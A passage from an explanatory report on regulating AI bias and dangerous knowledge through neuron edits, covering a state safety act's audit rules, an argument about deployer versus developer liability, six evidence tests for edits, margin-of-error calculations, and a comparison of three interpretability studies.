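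Each of these developers must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. An auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its duty to follow the framework. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but can require auditors to read them on its premises and can restrict their notes and copies. This access may be enough for checking documents, but the restrictions would make it hard to repeat an experiment on a model's neurons.

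The auditor must also assess the developer's "internal controls". This seems to mean how the company is run, not the inside of the model, because the act goes on to mention the senior staff responsible for implementation. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that the act doesn't define the term any further.

A neuron edit could become part of an audit if a developer chose to rely on one. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to remove the neurons behind a model's knowledge of chemical weapons before release. The auditor would check whether the developer had removed them, but the model might still be able to give dangerous instructions, because removing those neurons may not remove the knowledge. A careful auditor would also ask for test results. A developer that knew the edit had failed couldn't legally claim that it had worked, because the act bans materially false or misleading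 statements about catastrophic risk.

Developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, which they can do in a system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety. The act neither requires developers to examine the model's internal workings for an assessment nor rules it out. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so someone harmed by a model couldn't use this law to sue the developer.

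### Should the company that uses a model be liable?

Ma and colleagues use evidence from inside a model for a different purpose. They argue from their neuron experiments to a conclusion about who should be responsible for bias. The argument has four premises, the last of which they mostly leave implicit:

1. A model's racial bias is partly specific to the context, such as buying a car or planning childcare costs.
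2. Removing the context-specific part takes knowledge of that context, and sometimes private data, which the developer of a general model usually lacks.
3. The deployer, meaning the company that puts the model to a particular use, knows that use and controls it.
4. Liability works best when it falls on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm.

They conclude that liability for deployers may be a necessary part of dealing with bias in general-purpose models. They also suggest that the developer may be a less effective target for liability, unless it can get data about how the deployer uses the model. In *Mobley v. Workday*, one of their examples, they think Workday's liability shouldn't automatically extend to a company that supplies Workday with a general model.

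Julian Nyarko, one of the researchers, says in Stanford University's *New study takes novel approach to mitigating bias in LLMs* that there are good reasons to hold developers accountable for some of the harm too. The article adds that regulators could require deployers to carry out rigorous bias audits. It also says the researchers tested hiring decisions, but the prompts in the paper concern purchases, services, activities and personal finance. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about hiring, the kind of decision at issue in the Workday case.

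The experiments are meant to support the premise about context. Ma and colleagues used one model and names associated with only two races, and the weaker result with neurons from other subjects may be partly because they removed fewer of them. They chose their cut-offs after trying 66 combinations. When they left extreme answers in the data, the pattern was similar but weaker. They acknowledge that the loss of effectiveness in new contexts may vary with the model and its training data, and that their conclusions are closely tied to their methods.

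Karvonen and Marks used a different method, erasing directions in a model's activations, and it carried over well from invented scenarios to real résumés. If that result holds up, a developer could make one general repair that helps many deployers, even though no single neuron drives the bias everywhere. Failing to remove bias with one set of neurons doesn't show that developers have no general repair.

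An employer that uses a model over the internet usually can't see its activations or change its weights, so it can't make the repair that Ma and colleagues tested. It can change the model's instructions, test the results or switch to another model. The developer can edit the model but may not know how the employer uses it. This suggests that they should share information. A rule that made only one of them liable could give the other less reason to cooperate.

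"Deployer" can also mean different companies. Ma and colleagues use it for a company that adapts a general model into a hiring tool. Under the AI Act, that company is the provider, and the deployer is the employer that uses the tool. Article 10 requires the provider to deal with bias. So if liability should reach the deployer, as Ma and colleagues argue, it isn't obvious whether an employer with 20 staff should be as responsible as the company that sold it the tool.

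The premise about prevention is a choice about what liability is for, which facts about neurons can't settle. A legislator may also care about who profits from a tool, who can afford to compensate people, and whom a rejected applicant can identify. If liability depended on where a model represents its bias, it could shift from one company to another whenever a new model was built differently. An applicant rejected because of her race would have a claim against the developer one year and against the employer the next, even though the harm to her was the same.

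There is still a good case for making deployers test for bias that doesn't depend on neurons. Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only after adding realistic details about the company, and the deployer is the one that knows those details. The argument for relieving developers of responsibility is much weaker because it depends on general repairs being ineffective.

### Six tests for an edit

A regulator who can't rely on a neuron's label, or on the fact that someone removed it, could ask for evidence on six points:

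1. **New contexts.** The improvement should appear on requests that differ in subject and format from those used to choose the neurons. Some should only hint at a person's group, for instance through a name.
2. **Other groups.** The developer should measure every group that the edit could affect, since an edit that helps one can harm another.
3. **General ability.** The tests should include ordinary questions about the groups concerned, as well as an average over general knowledge.
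4. **Statistical uncertainty.** The report should give margins of error and compare the edit with removing the same number of random neurons.
5. **Later training.** The developer should train the edited model further and repeat the tests.
6. **Independent repetition.** Someone with no stake in the method should get a similar result.

The uncertainty test can take more data than people expect. Suppose a model offers interviews to about half of all applicants, and an auditor tests $n$ different applicants from each of two groups. The 95% margin of error on the gap between their interview rates is roughly

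$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

With 1,000 applicants per group, the margin of error is 4.4 percentage points, so a measured gap of 2 points could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to one point would require about 19,200 applicants per group.

Matched pairs are much more efficient. If the auditor submits every résumé under two names, and the model changes its decision on a share $d$ of the pairs, the margin of error for $n$ pairs is at most about $1.96\sqrt{d/n}$. When $d$ is 5%, about 1,900 pairs give a margin of one percentage point. But an auditor who checks 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the checks are independent. The auditor should therefore use new résumés to retest any group that looks badly treated.

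The table applies the six points to three studies that chose the neurons to remove in different ways.

| Test | Liu and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Martra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contexts | Bias fell on a separate benchmark | Other subjects' neurons closed 37% of the gap | The same number of neurons had opposite effects in two models |
| Other groups | The neurons found depended on the pair of groups | Only Black and white names were compared | Removing age neurons shifted a religion score |
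| General ability | Language scores fell by less than a point | At least 98% of answers stayed plausible | The smaller Llama model kept 99.49% of its scores |
| Uncertainty | Random neurons had little effect on the first test | There was no comparison with random neurons | One apparent improvement was ten answers in 600 |
| Later training | Unknown | Not tested | Other neurons could still take over |
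| Independent repetition | An adapted version worked on newer models, with larger losses | None known | None known |

Liu and colleagues' method does best, partly because Gamboa and colleagues later adapted it to current models. A developer could reasonably use it to produce a candidate repair, but a regulator shouldn't accept the original BERT results as evidence about a different model.

Which tests matter most depends on the decision. For a hiring tool that its developer will never retrain, it hardly matters whether later training could undo the edit, but margins of error and effects on other groups matter a great deal. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the effect of later training may matter most. A developer that claims to have removed knowledge of chemical weapons should try to train that knowledge back in and report how long this takes, as *Beyond Data Filtering* did for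 the removable part of its network.

Some failures are also easier to notice than others. An employer that keeps checking its interview rates can find out that an edit to a hiring tool has stopped working and switch the tool off, but the first sign that an edit failed to remove weapons knowledge could be an attack. Changing very few neurons can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. A developer trying to remove weapons knowledge could use neuron removal as an extra precaution, but it should keep its filters and limits on access as strict as before.
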